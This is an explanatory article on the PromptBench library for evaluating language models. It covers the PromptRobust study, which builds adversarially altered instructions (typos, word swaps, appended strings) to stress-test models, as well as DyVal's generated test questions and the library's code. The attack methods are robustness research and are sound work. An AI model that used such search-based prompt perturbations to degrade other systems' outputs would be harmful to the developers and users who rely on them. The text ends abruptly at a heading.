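# PromptBench: a unified library for evaluating large language models

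## What PromptBench is, and the June 2023 study of altered prompts it began as

PromptBench is an open-source Python library for testing large language models, which are programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text in response to an input. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) presented it in *PromptBench*, published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Kaijie Zhu and Qinlin Zhao are joint first authors, Jindong Wang is the corresponding author, and Hao Chen and Xing Xie are the other two authors. They did most of the work at Microsoft Research Asia. The library provides one interface to models, test data, instructions and ways of corrupting those instructions. It also includes DyVal, a method for generating fresh reasoning questions.

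PromptBench was first the name of a June 2023 study of how typos and rewording in instructions affect language models. The study's team was larger than the library's and included four of the library team's five members. In December 2023, the library team described a general library that had grown out of the study. The library kept the name and the study is now called PromptRobust, so a 2023 paper that cites "PromptBench" probably refers to the study.

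In PromptBench, the prompt is only the instruction, such as "classify this sentence as positive or negative", and the sample is the item the instruction applies to. Elsewhere, "prompt" often means the whole input. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. One prompt normally serves a whole benchmark. For example, the same instruction goes before each of the 872 sentences in SST-2, a sentiment test.

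The study altered prompts because one corrupted prompt can spoil 872 answers. Earlier robustness tests mostly corrupted samples, each of which can spoil only one answer.

### How the study makes an altered prompt

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, state the aim as an optimisation problem. Take a model f, a prompt P, and a dataset D of samples x with correct answers y. The attack looks for the change δ that achieves

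max over δ in C of Σ L( f([P + δ, x]), y ), summed over every (x, y) in D.

L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. C is the set of permitted changes, which is limited to keep the instruction's meaning intact. Without limits, the best attack would be to replace the instruction with a different one.

The result is an "adversarial prompt", though Zhu and colleagues stress that they want to imitate ordinary users' slips, not to break anything. That aim is in some tension with the formula, which selects the worst typo available, whereas a careless typist makes typos more or less at random.

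The June 2023 study adapted seven existing methods of altering prompts, at four levels. None needs access to a model's internals, so they also work on closed models such as ChatGPT. The examples below all start from "As a mathematics instructor, calculate the answer to the following problem related to".

| Level | Method | Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | TextBugger | Typos | "instructorr", "answers" |
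| Character | DeepWordBug | Typos | "iestructor", "answex" |
| Word | TextFooler | Near-synonyms | "prof", "calculate the address" |
| Word | BertAttack | Words that fit the context | "calculate the sum" |
| Sentence | CheckList | A random ten-character string at the end | "KjPJJ2a7RB" |
| Sentence | StressTest | An irrelevant truism at the end | "and false is not true" |
| Semantic | Translation | A prompt from another language, put into English | "Compute the result of" |

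For the last row, GPT-4 wrote ten prompts per dataset in each of six languages (Chinese, French, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Korean), and Google's translator turned them into English.

The limits differ by method. DeepWordBug may make up to 30 single-character edits, which is a lot for an instruction of under ninety characters. TextFooler must keep both each new word and the whole sentence above set scores for similarity to the original. It still changed "calculate the answer" to "calculate the address", which means something different.

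### The performance drop rate

The study covers tasks with different scoring rules and very different starting scores, so raw drops are hard to compare. Zhu and colleagues use a ratio instead, the performance drop rate (PDR):

PDR = 1 − (score with the altered prompt ÷ score with the original prompt)

If accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, the PDR is 1 − 60/90, or 0.33, which means the model has lost a third of its score. A negative PDR means the altered prompt raised the score.

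When the starting score is low, even a small change has an outsized effect on the ratio. A rise from 5% to 10% gives 1 − 10/5 = −1. In an average, that five-point gain would cancel three falls from 90% to 60%.

### Design and results

The study started with nine models. Zhu and colleagues excluded three from the attacks because they did so poorly with ordinary prompts. The remaining six were Flan-T5-large and Flan-UL2 (both from Google), Vicuna-13B, Llama2-13B-chat, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The study used 13 datasets covering eight tasks, including sentiment, grammar, translation and mathematics. Building one adversarial prompt took about a hundred passes through a dataset, so the team sampled at most 1,000 items from each language-understanding dataset (200 for ChatGPT and GPT-4) and used 160 mathematics problems.

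For each dataset, the researchers wrote ten prompts that describe the task and ten that give the model a role ("in the role of a sentiment analysis tool"). Each prompt had a zero-shot version, with no worked examples, and a few-shot version, with three. They kept the best three prompts of each of these four types and altered them with all seven methods, which makes 84 adversarial prompts per model and dataset. Five models on 13 datasets would give 5,460, but the published total is 4,788 because it excludes Vicuna and Llama2 on four datasets where their output was meaningless.

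Five people then judged whether 100 of the altered prompts, excluding those with sentence-level changes, still meant the same as the originals. At least 85% passed. The standard looks lenient, because the raters accepted "Resolve the following mathematical answer along with", though they rejected an instruction to "pause between 'positive' and 'negative'". Excluding the unacceptable prompts lowered BertAttack's mean PDR only from 0.33 to 0.31, so by the raters' standard, outright changes of meaning account for little of the performance drop.

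Attacks that swapped words reduced performance most, with a mean performance drop rate (PDR) of 0.33 for BertAttack and 0.31 for TextFooler. The mean was 0.22 for the translated prompts, 0.21 for TextBugger, 0.17 for DeepWordBug, 0.12 for CheckList and 0.11 for StressTest. The standard deviations were about as large as the means (0.34 for BertAttack), so the same method could sharply reduce performance on one prompt and have no effect on another.

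The mean drop in performance was 0.08 for GPT-4 and UL2, 0.13 for T5-large, 0.18 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Llama2 and 0.69 for Vicuna. It was 0.21 for few-shot prompts and 0.33 to 0.34 for zero-shot prompts. This may be because the model can work out the task from the examples in a few-shot prompt even when the instruction is garbled.

### How far the numbers hold

Zhu and colleagues give the average drop from word-level attacks as 39% in their introduction but 33% in their results. Their table supports the lower figure.

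GPT-4's good score is a bigger problem. Attacking it directly would have cost too much, so the team gave it the prompts they had built against ChatGPT. Such prompts do much less damage to other models. BertAttack lowered ChatGPT's performance by 0.34 on average, but the most damaging of ChatGPT's BertAttack prompts lowered T5-large's by only 0.05 and UL2's by only 0.08. Averaged over all seven methods, ChatGPT's prompts lowered performance by about 0.03 for T5-large, about 0.02 for UL2 and 0.08 for GPT-4. This is the nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison, and GPT-4 was the most fragile of the three. Zhu and colleagues warn that weak transfer may explain GPT-4's apparent strength.

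The transfer results also give a better idea of how models handle ordinary users' slips, because a prompt built to mislead a different model is closer to such a slip than one tuned by a search to the model under test. Most of the transferred prompts did little harm to T5-large, UL2 or ChatGPT, which suggests that the headline PDRs describe something near the worst case.

Some PDRs are also measured against low baselines. Vicuna scored 21% on SST-2 with unaltered prompts, where random guessing would score about 50%, so its PDR of 0.69 is a proportion of an already low score. The ratio can also vary widely. BertAttack prompts transferred from T5-large to Vicuna produced a mean PDR of −1.39, with a standard deviation of 5.67.

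Llama2 follows the same pattern. Its PDR was between 0.24 and 0.38 on the four datasets where its unaltered score beat chance (SST-2, CoLA, MNLI and MMLU), and between 0.51 and 0.84 on the five where it scored below chance. A model that does worse than guessing on a two-way question is probably not answering in the expected form, so the PDRs may partly reflect the study's scoring rule.

### Fragile models or rigid scoring?

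In an appendix to PromptRobust, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on AdvGLUE, a set of corrupted samples. On the sentiment portion, it scored 63.51% with clean prompts, 2.03% with TextFooler prompts and 0.00% with BertAttack prompts. To score zero on a two-way task, a model must either pick the wrong label every time, which takes as much skill as picking the right one, or give replies that the scorer cannot match to a label. The second seems far more likely. The paper prints one such reply, "None of the above choices", to a DeepWordBug prompt.

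This is still a failure for a developer whose software expects the word "positive". It is a different failure from misreading the sentence.

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) make the general case by running seven models on six benchmarks under twelve prompt templates and scoring most of the answers in two ways. Conventional scoring either compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options or extracts the answer by a fixed rule. In the alternative, a second language model judges whether the reply matches the correct answer. For Google's Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The ranking of the four open models also became far more stable, as the mean rank correlation between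 templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods agreed on a mathematics benchmark where the conventional scorer already recognised equivalent expressions.

A good part of the reported sensitivity was therefore an artefact, but there is evidence in the same paper that some of it was real. Human annotators marked the answers to 50 questions per dataset under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but it also means that for about one question in four, changing the template changed whether the answer was right. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the share was 48%. Neither rigid matching nor random sampling explains this, because people did the marking and the models decoded deterministically. The cause may be half-guessing, since Gemma-2 is a small model and small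 changes to a prompt are likely to change such a model's answers to very hard questions.

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) respond by asking how sensitive a judge model is to wording itself, if it is meant to absorb that sensitivity. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each under two equivalent instructions. They measured how much each judge's answers differed between the two, then subtracted how much its answers differed when the wording was identical. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than the threshold they had set for practical importance. The reduction was largest when judges rated a summary's coherence from one to five.

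This is a fair warning, but it does not undermine the main finding of Hua and colleagues. They kept the judge's instruction fixed while varying the model's, so a judge sensitive to the wording of its instruction might shift all twelve scores together without creating the agreement between them. Checking a reply against a known answer is also easier than rating coherence, and it was not among the four tasks.

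### Averages hold steadier than answers

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish average scores from results on individual questions. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, on free-form questions. They checked every paraphrase for equivalence with two automatic filters and used deterministic decoding. Average accuracy typically changed by 0 to 5 points, but for up to 23% of questions, the model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original wording.

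The most extreme case was a small Qwen model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Taking the majority result over the paraphrases changed 23% of its individual results but left its accuracy the same, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Stronger models' results changed less often (GPT-4.1's changed on 3% of school mathematics problems), and larger models were generally more consistent.

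PDR cannot detect any of this because it compares two totals, so it can be zero even when a fifth of the answers have changed.

### Does it persist in newer models?

Every model in PromptRobust is obsolete, but newer models still score lower when their prompts are altered. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open models, altering the questions themselves and not just a shared instruction. Over six multiple-choice benchmarks, the worst word-level change (such as typos, split words or extra spaces) lowered GPT-5's score by an average of 9.3 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.5. Paraphrasing lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude's by 0.4.

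Those drops come from the worst change in each group, so they overstate the typical loss. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning. Still, a single alteration changed the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's correctness to the form of the prompt. They call this an upper bound because they ran each test once and could not separate the effect of wording from chance.

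In PromptRobust, in 2023, word swaps did more damage than typos, but in Brittlebench typos and broken spacing do more damage than rewording. This is surely due in part to method, since BertAttack searches for the most harmful synonym, while Brittlebench uses GPT-4o to write a normal paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues point out that GPT-4o may also tidy up a question as it rewrites it.

The best evidence on the models of late 2026 comes from Google's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026). Its 544 prompts, which people find easy, form 136 families of four close variants, and 18 models answered each prompt six times. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the same five averaged 85.8%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model always failed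 and half from prompts that it sometimes passed. Wording alone could explain only the first half.

The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and right on all four tries for 97.5% of prompts, so chance explains very little of what it gets wrong. It fails particular prompts nearly every time, but it solved at least one variant in every family.

Phrasing is only one possible explanation for this. The variants rename things, reorder clauses or change a picture, and some have a different correct answer. Kelly and colleagues also kept only prompts that at least one earlier model had failed. Errors in reading images, which PromptRobust never tested, made up 73% of the wrong answers. On the text-only families, the nine best models scored 83% to 97% under the sixteen-for-sixteen rule. But small differences between near-identical questions clearly matter. In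 one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, on 78 of 108 tries, while there were 11 failures on the other three variants combined.

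## Test questions generated afresh: the DyVal method of September 2023

PromptRobust altered the instructions but kept the published test questions, which may already be in a model's training data. Most benchmarks are on the internet, and developers train language models on as much of the internet as they can gather. When test questions or answers get into the training data, which is called data contamination, scores go up without the model being better at the task.

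There is good evidence that contamination happens. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) cites an experiment on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in which GPT-4 guessed the exact wording of a missing answer option 57% of the time. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes a less obvious route, in which a company collects the questions that researchers send to its closed model. Developers also use large models to generate training data for smaller ones, which makes contamination even harder to avoid.

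Published tests also stay equally hard while models improve, so after a while they no longer separate a good model from a better one.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DyVal*, address both problems with a program that generates new questions at test time, at whatever difficulty the tester chooses. This general approach is called dynamic evaluation. Three of PromptBench's five authors, Kaijie Zhu, Jindong Wang and Xing Xie, also worked on DyVal.

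### How DyVal builds a question

DyVal has three parts. A generator makes a random problem, a set of constraints keeps the problem valid (no division by zero, for example) and fixes its difficulty, and a description function puts it into English.

For arithmetic and logic, the problem is a tree. Each leaf holds a given value, and every other node holds an operation to perform on the nodes below it. The value of the top node, the root, is the answer. The generator works from the top down. Suppose it picks subtraction for the root, then multiplication and a square root for the two nodes below, and finally draws 5, 2 and 9 for the leaves. The description function writes a sentence for each node and adds a question:

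- The value of A is 5.
- The value of B is 2.
- C gets its value by multiplying together the value of A and B.
- The value of D is 9.
- E gets its value by taking the square root of the value that D has.
- F gets its value by subtracting the value of E from the value of C.
- What is the value of F?

C is 10 and E is 3, so F is 7. The program works this out as it builds the tree, so nobody has to write an answer key. The tester can then make the question harder in five ways:

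| Change | In this example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| More depth | B is now G minus H, where G is 8 and H is 6 | 7, with an extra step |
| More width | C multiplies three numbers: A, B and a new leaf of 3 | 27 |
| Extra link | F subtracts B as well as E | 5 |
| Irrelevant text | "The value of K is 8", which nothing else uses | 7 |
| Order | The sentence about F comes first, or the order is random | 7 |

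Extra depth lowered GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores most.

These questions are dull to read. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 turn one into a story about a warehouse, in which the square root of 4 became four crates that stack into the space of two. They left the idea for future work because they had no good way to check that such a story was still correct.

### How often questions repeat

Take a tree of depth d in which every operation has w inputs. It has w^(d−1) leaves and (w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1) operations. If there are k possible operations and n possible leaf values, two random trees are identical only when every one of those choices matches, which has probability

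P = 1 ÷ [ k^((w^(d−1) − 1)/(w − 1)) × n^(w^(d−1)) ].

A tree of depth 4 and width 2 has 7 operations and 8 leaves. With 6 possible operations and 10 possible values, there are 6^7 × 10^8, or about 2.8 × 10^13, possible trees, so P is about 3.6 × 10^−14. Zhu and colleagues put it at around 10^−15, which is too low by a factor of about 36. The error makes no practical difference, since exact repeats are very rare either way.

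Repeated questions are common at the easiest level, however. With depth 2 and width 2, the same formula gives only 600 possible questions. A random set of 500 would contain about 340 different ones, and fewer still once we account for square roots and squares, which take one input instead of two. At depth 3, there are already more than two million possible questions.

Some of DyVal's tasks use general graphs instead of trees. For a graph with n nodes, Zhu and colleagues give a bound of 1/(n−1)! on the chance of a match. Their appendix calls it a lower bound, but an upper bound is needed to show that matches are rare.

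A developer can also greatly raise a model's DyVal score without having any of the test questions, by training it on other questions of the same type. Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on at most a few hundred generated questions per task and then tested it on harder ones. Its accuracy rose from 50.00% to 96.53% on reachability (whether one node in a graph leads to another) and from 55.27% to 85.10% on abductive logic (working back from a conclusion to its premises). They have some reason to present this training as a second use for DyVal, because a Llama2 model trained on DyVal questions also improved on six existing benchmarks.

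In their 2025 survey, *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, Chen, Chen and colleagues warn that public data made by fixed rules can become a source of contamination. *GeoSym127K* (2026) uses one program to make both training and test questions in geometry. It removes every test question from the training data, but does not claim that the test measures performance on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

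### The 2023 experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested eight models on seven tasks: arithmetic, pairs of linear equations, boolean logic, deductive logic, abductive logic, reachability, and finding the largest-sum path through a graph. Each task had four difficulty levels. The levels ranged from depth 2 to 4 for most of the tree tasks and from 7 to 20 nodes for the graph tasks. Each set had 500 questions, and the team ran everything with three random seeds.

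GPT-4 did best overall, followed by GPT-3.5-Turbo. In arithmetic, with the sentences in logical order, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.0% at the easiest level to 79.3% at the hardest, and GPT-3.5-Turbo's fell from 95.0% to 72.4%. GPT-4 was weak on linear equations, scoring 56–59% at the easiest level and 34–39% at the hardest, depending on the order of the sentences. On abductive logic, its accuracy fell from 83–94% at the first level to 50–65% at the third.

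Raising the difficulty level did not always lower scores. GPT-3.5-Turbo's score on abductive logic rose from 38% to 56% between the first level and the third. The order of the description also had mixed effects. Zhu and colleagues write that describing a graph in reverse order lowered GPT-4's reachability score by 13.67 points, but in their table the score at the hardest level is 13.67 points higher with the reverse order.

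There is another reason to be cautious about the abductive scores. The paper prints three of GPT-4's failures on this task, but in all three GPT-4's final answer, "N/A", matches the answer given as correct, so either the printed examples or the scoring contained mistakes. In one of the three, "N/A" is also wrong by the task's own rules. The question states that the root is false, which makes everything that implies it false, down to the leaf in question, so the answer should be "False".

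The team also gave 82 people with university degrees five problems from each mathematics and logic task at the hardest level. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo beat the human average on most of them. This probably reflects the format more than reasoning ability, since keeping track of a dozen or more labels such as "aaf" is tedious for a person. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that such problems are harder for people than for models.

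### Contamination or unreadable answers?

Four models (Flan-T5-large, phi-1.5, WizardMath-13B and Xwin-13B) scored zero or almost zero on every task. Phi-1.5, WizardMath and Xwin had excellent results on existing benchmarks, so Zhu and colleagues suggest that contamination or poor training data may be the cause.

Contamination is unlikely to explain a score of zero, because Boolean logic and reachability questions have two possible answers and guessing alone should get about half of them right. A more likely explanation, as with GPT-4's zero on a two-way sentiment task in PromptRobust, is that the scorer could not read the answers. Each model had to put its answer between triple angle brackets, which a small model could easily fail to do.

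This is an inference from the experiment's design, because Zhu and colleagues do not report the four models' replies. But some of their other results fit it. Llama2-13B-chat scored only 8% to 25% on boolean logic, well below chance, and many of its replies on reachability contained no answer. Flan-T5-large scored 86% in a small extra experiment with generated sentiment questions, so it could handle a two-way choice on new text.

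DyVal's questions are new and also look quite different from those in published tests. A model might do badly for either reason, so even a low score with readable answers would not prove contamination.

### Rewriting existing questions: MSTemp and DyVal 2

DyVal works best for problems that a program can solve. Members of the PromptBench team also worked on two methods that start from existing questions, so they can also test language and general knowledge.

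*Meta Semantic Template for Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes MSTemp, which PromptBench includes as its "semantic" protocol. A language model rewords a test sentence, so "I am happy today" might become "Today brings me immense joy". A filter discards versions whose meaning differs too much from the original. A parser then finds words to replace, and replacing them gives sentences like "Bob brings Alice immense joy". Each new sentence keeps the original's label.

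Liu and colleagues tried this only on SST-2, the sentiment test. Flan-T5-large lost 5.9% of its original accuracy and Llama2-7b lost 12.3%. They call the work unfinished and say that swapping words can introduce grammatical errors. The filter runs before the swap, so nothing checks whether the label still fits the final sentence. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from wrong labels.

DyVal 2, introduced in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), uses GPT-4-Turbo both as a "probing agent" that rewrites a question and as a "judge agent" that accepts the new version or sends it back. The method can reword the question, reword the answer options, shuffle them, add unhelpful background, and add another wrong option. With all five changes, GPT-4-Turbo's own accuracy on MMLU fell from 84.40% to 68.86%.

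Thirty people checked 1,800 rewritten questions. They judged 94% equivalent to the original and found that 97% still had the right answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that some questions drifted from their original meaning, but errors of this kind could explain only a small part of the fall in scores. However, extra background and a fifth option also make a question harder, even for a model that has never seen the original. To separate this effect from memorisation, Zhu and colleagues had experts write 30 new reasoning questions. GPT-4 scored 60% on them both before and after rewriting, as expected if memorisation explains the fall on MMLU, but 30 questions are too few to settle it.

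### What later research found

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, ran a much better controlled test of 20 ways to update a benchmark, including DyVal 2's. They chose ten models that showed no signs of contamination, then deliberately trained copies of them on the test questions. They measured:

- **fidelity**, the share of questions on which a clean model gets the same result (right or wrong) before and after the update;
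- **resistance**, the share of updated questions on which training on the originals does not change the result.

No method resisted contamination significantly better than the unchanged questions on all five benchmarks. On MMLU, DyVal 2's full set of changes raised resistance under heavy contamination from 0.852 to 0.889, but its fidelity was only 0.686. On another benchmark, the rewriting turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

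The fidelity figure slightly underrates DyVal 2. Shuffling the answer options does not change a question's meaning, yet shuffling alone gave a fidelity of 0.814 on MMLU. Much of the loss therefore comes from models changing their answers for no good reason, as they did in Faghih and colleagues' paraphrase experiments.

Sun and colleagues did not test the original DyVal, but they tested methods that use a language model to write new questions on the same subject. One of these reached a resistance of about 0.97 on MMLU, with a fidelity of 0.655. The basic trade-off seems to be that when a question is so new that a model can't answer it from memory, it usually also tests something slightly different.

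*DARG* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2024), two of whose authors had also worked on DyVal, seeks a compromise between DyVal and DyVal 2. It criticises DyVal's templates for their lack of linguistic variety and DyVal 2 for being hard to control. Its method extracts the graph of reasoning steps from an existing question, enlarges it by rule, and has a language model turn it into a new question in the original style. A second model then solves the new question by writing code, and the system accepts the question only if the answers agree. Claude 3 Opus scored 95% on the original school mathematics problems, but its score dropped by 54.2% when the graphs were four steps deeper.

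In their survey, Chen and colleagues rate dynamic benchmarks on six criteria, including correct answers, few repeats, stable difficulty and variety, and give DyVal full or partial credit on all six. The main complaint about DyVal in 2026 is its narrow range. *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) credits it with pioneering the approach but notes that its templates restrict it to areas such as mathematics, logic puzzles and algorithms. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation* bases its questions on textbooks instead, so it can test knowledge as well as reasoning.

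Researchers still use DyVal where a narrow range isn't a problem. *QuickScope* (2026), a method for finding questions a model gets wrong, uses it as a test bed with trees up to depth 10. With two inputs per operation, a full tree of that depth has 512 leaves, compared with eight at the hardest level in 2023.

According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability*, models' scores on old benchmarks still correlate with their scores on fresh ones, so a contaminated test can give a rough idea of which model is better even if its scores are too high.

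## One interface for models, data, prompts and attacks, December 2023 to August 2024

PromptRobust's altered prompts and DyVal's generated questions came from separate research projects. The PromptBench library, first released on 5 December 2023, lets researchers run both with the same few objects they would use for an ordinary accuracy test. Zhu and colleagues designed it mainly for research and contrast it with tools such as LangChain and LlamaIndex, which help developers build applications on language models.

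### An ordinary test in four steps

A test needs a dataset, a model, at least one prompt template (a wording of the instruction with a slot for the sample) and a way to turn each reply into something a program can score. This program tests Flan-T5-large on SST-2:

```python
import promptbench as pb

# 1. Data
reviews = pb.DatasetLoader.load_dataset("sst2")

# 2. Model
t5 = pb.LLMModel(model="google/flan-t5-large",
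                 max_new_tokens=10, temperature=0.0001)

# 3. Prompt templates
templates = pb.Prompt([
    "Is the opinion in this sentence positive or negative? {content}",
    "Label this film review as positive or negative: {content}",
])

# 4. Processing and scoring
def to_label(word):
    return {"negative": 0, "positive": 1}.get(word, -1)

truth = [r["label"] for r in reviews]
for template in templates:
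    guesses = []
    for r in reviews:
        reply = t5(pb.InputProcess.basic_format(template, r))
        guesses.append(pb.OutputProcess.cls(reply, to_label))
    print(template, pb.Eval.compute_cls_accuracy(guesses, truth))
```

Each SST-2 record holds a sentence under the name "content" and a label, 0 for negative or 1 for positive. The model can write at most ten tokens (word fragments), and the near-zero temperature removes almost all randomness. In the last step, `basic_format` puts the sentence into the slot, `cls` keeps the last word of the reply, and `to_label` turns that word into a number. Any word other than the two expected becomes −1, which matches neither label and so counts as wrong.

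PromptBench's official tutorial, *Basic Usage*, runs the same test with two other templates, one asking the model to classify the sentence and the other to determine its emotion. Accuracy is 0.947 with both, which means each template produced 826 right answers out of 872, though perhaps on different sentences.

### Changing one part at a time

To try another supported model, the user changes the model name and, for a closed model such as GPT-4, adds an access key. To try another prompt, the user edits the list of prompts.

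Changing the data takes more work. PromptBench loads every language dataset with the same function, *dataload.dataload*, which takes the type of problem as an extra argument for mathematics data and the languages for translation data. But for a new dataset, the user usually also has to write or choose new templates, a new way of reading the answers and sometimes a different metric.

Small choices in output processing can greatly change a score. Under the last-word rule, "The sentence is positive overall" counts as wrong, and "not positive" counts as positive. PromptBench's reference pages describe two alternatives, one that splits the reply at a marker and keeps the last part, and one that searches for a pattern.

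In another PromptBench tutorial, *Prompt Engineering*, GPT-3.5-Turbo correctly answers four of five school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset, but the printed score is 0.4 instead of 0.8. The tutorial does not explain the difference. The scorer probably rejected two of the right answers because they end in a full stop ("##3." and "##540."), which would leave two correct out of five.

### The same objects in an attack or a DyVal test

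To run an attack, the user wraps the fourth step in a function that takes a template, a dataset and a model and returns the accuracy. In PromptBench's *Prompt Attack*, the user passes this function to an `Attack` object, along with the model, the data, the template and the name of one of the seven methods. The user also lists words that the attack must not change, such as the two labels and the name of the slot. The result contains the original and attacked prompts, their scores and the performance drop rate.

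The tutorial's example is too small to show much. It adds irrelevant truisms to a prompt for ten SST-2 sentences, and Flan-T5-large's accuracy stays at 100%.

An attack that searches for the most harmful change depends only on the score, so a reply that the scoring function can't read counts the same as a wrong answer. If a typo merely leads the model to add a word after "positive", the last-word rule counts the attack as successful. Anyone who wants to measure misunderstanding therefore needs a tolerant scoring function before starting the attack.

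A DyVal test replaces the first step. The user asks for, say, 500 arithmetic problems of depth 3 with two inputs per operation, and gets records that work with the same model object and formatting function. The answers need a separate parser that looks for DyVal's triple angle brackets.

In the example in PromptBench's *DyVal Evaluation*, the right answer is 48. Flan-T5-large answers 1, with the closing brackets but without the opening ones, and the parser returns an empty answer. Where the opening brackets should be, the raw output has the marker for text outside the model's vocabulary. The model was probably unable to write them at all. If so, it would have scored zero on every DyVal task however well it reasoned, which is strong support for a formatting explanation of its zeros in the 2023 experiment. (In this case its answer was also wrong.)

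### What the library covers, and how users extend it

The journal paper lists 12 tasks and 22 public datasets. The tasks are sentiment, grammar, duplicate sentences, inference between sentences, general knowledge, reading comprehension, translation, mathematics, logic, common sense, symbol manipulation and a simple algorithmic task (checking whether brackets match). The library also supports seven datasets that combine images and text, which are not included in the 22. The language models range from small open ones, such as phi-1.5, to GPT-4.

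The library keeps PromptRobust's four prompt types (task-based or role-based, each with or without worked examples). It also has tools to run tests in batches, show which words a model attends to, count the words that attacks change, and try spelling correction as a defence.

PromptBench's *Adding new modules* explains how to extend the library:

| Addition | What the user writes | Where the user registers it |
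|---|---|---|
| Dataset | A class that loads the samples, preferably as dictionaries | The data loader |
| Model | A class with the model and its tokenizer, and optionally its own prediction function | The function that creates models |
| Prompting method | A class with a set-up function and a query function | A map from method names to classes |
| Metric, or input or output processing | A function in the existing class | No registration step |

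These steps edit the library's own files, so a colleague who installs the standard version will not have the addition. For a single experiment, it is simpler to give the scoring loop a list of dictionaries with the right fields, which should work because the loop is the user's own code.

### Do special prompting methods help?

PromptBench includes six prompt-engineering methods, which are ways of wording or structuring a request to get better answers:

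- **Few-shot chain of thought** gives examples with their reasoning written out.
- **Zero-shot chain of thought** asks for step-by-step reasoning without examples.
- **EmotionPrompt** adds an emotional appeal, here "This is very important to my career."
- **Expert prompting** describes a suitable expert and tells the model to answer as that person.
- **Generated knowledge** has the model write down relevant facts first and then use them.
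- **Least-to-most** splits a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order.

The first four methods work with the same four datasets. PromptBench's *Prompt Engineering Benchmark* compares them with a baseline that uses none of the methods. Each cell below gives the percentage score for GPT-3.5-Turbo, then for the November 2023 version of GPT-4.

| Method | GSM8K (mathematics) | Dates | Object tracking | CommonsenseQA |
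|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 47.15 / 92.19 | 57.99 / 87.80 | 39.20 / 96.27 | 72.48 / 79.69 |
| Few-shot chain of thought | 40.33 / 85.89 | 49.32 / 92.14 | 63.20 / 90.26 | 67.81 / 85.59 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 18.50 / 87.34 | 80.49 / 87.53 | 66.00 / 99.07 | 65.85 / 79.85 |
| Expert prompting | 21.15 / 88.70 | 61.79 / 87.26 | 56.53 / 98.93 | 74.45 / 79.85 |
| EmotionPrompt | 57.24 / 90.83 | 66.12 / 87.80 | 29.87 / 95.73 | 70.68 / 80.34 |

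Of the 32 comparisons with the baseline, the methods scored higher in 15, lower in 16 and the same in one. Least-to-most was tested on a different pair of datasets. On a task of joining the last letters of words, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score from 7.2% to 79.8% and GPT-4's from 25.2% to 96.2%. On GSM8K, it raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score to 75.28% but lowered GPT-4's to 79.38%.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that no method beat the baseline on every dataset. That holds for the five methods with published results, although least-to-most beat the baseline on both of its datasets with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Three of the library's authors (Wang, Zhu and Xie) had also helped develop EmotionPrompt, and to their credit they published its losses along with its gains.

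Some of the scores seem to be poor measures of reasoning. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved three quarters of the GSM8K problems with least-to-most prompting, so its score of 18.5% when asked to reason step by step probably understates what it could solve. The scorer may have missed correct answers, as it seems to have done in the tutorial, or the token limit, which is 150 in the tutorial, may have cut replies short. Either problem would affect long, step-by-step answers most. The table is therefore weak evidence against any particular method, though it shows that a method's apparent value depends heavily on the model and the task.

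### The comparison with other libraries

A table in an appendix to the 2024 journal paper compares PromptBench with five other evaluation tools: OpenAI Evals, OpenCompass, promptfoo, LM Evaluation Harness and HELM. PromptBench's own authors made the table, and it covers categories in which PromptBench is strong.

The table understates what OpenCompass can do, judging by that project's documentation. It credits OpenCompass with customisable models and datasets but not with prompt attacks. The OpenCompass manual has instructions for running such attacks, on a page titled *Prompt Attack*, and also covers prompt templates, chain of thought and assessing data contamination. These pages are undated, so some of the features may be newer than the table. The attack feature also depends on PromptBench, whose code users must download first.

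Zhu and colleagues also write that LM Evaluation Harness does not support adversarial prompts, prompt engineering or dynamic evaluation. The harness may have lacked built-in tools for these, but researchers can still use it to compare many prompts if they prepare the prompts elsewhere. The team behind PromptEval, a method that PromptBench later adopted, generated 100 templates, built datasets from them with another library, Unitxt, and ran the tests in LM Evaluation Harness.

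### What the team added in 2024

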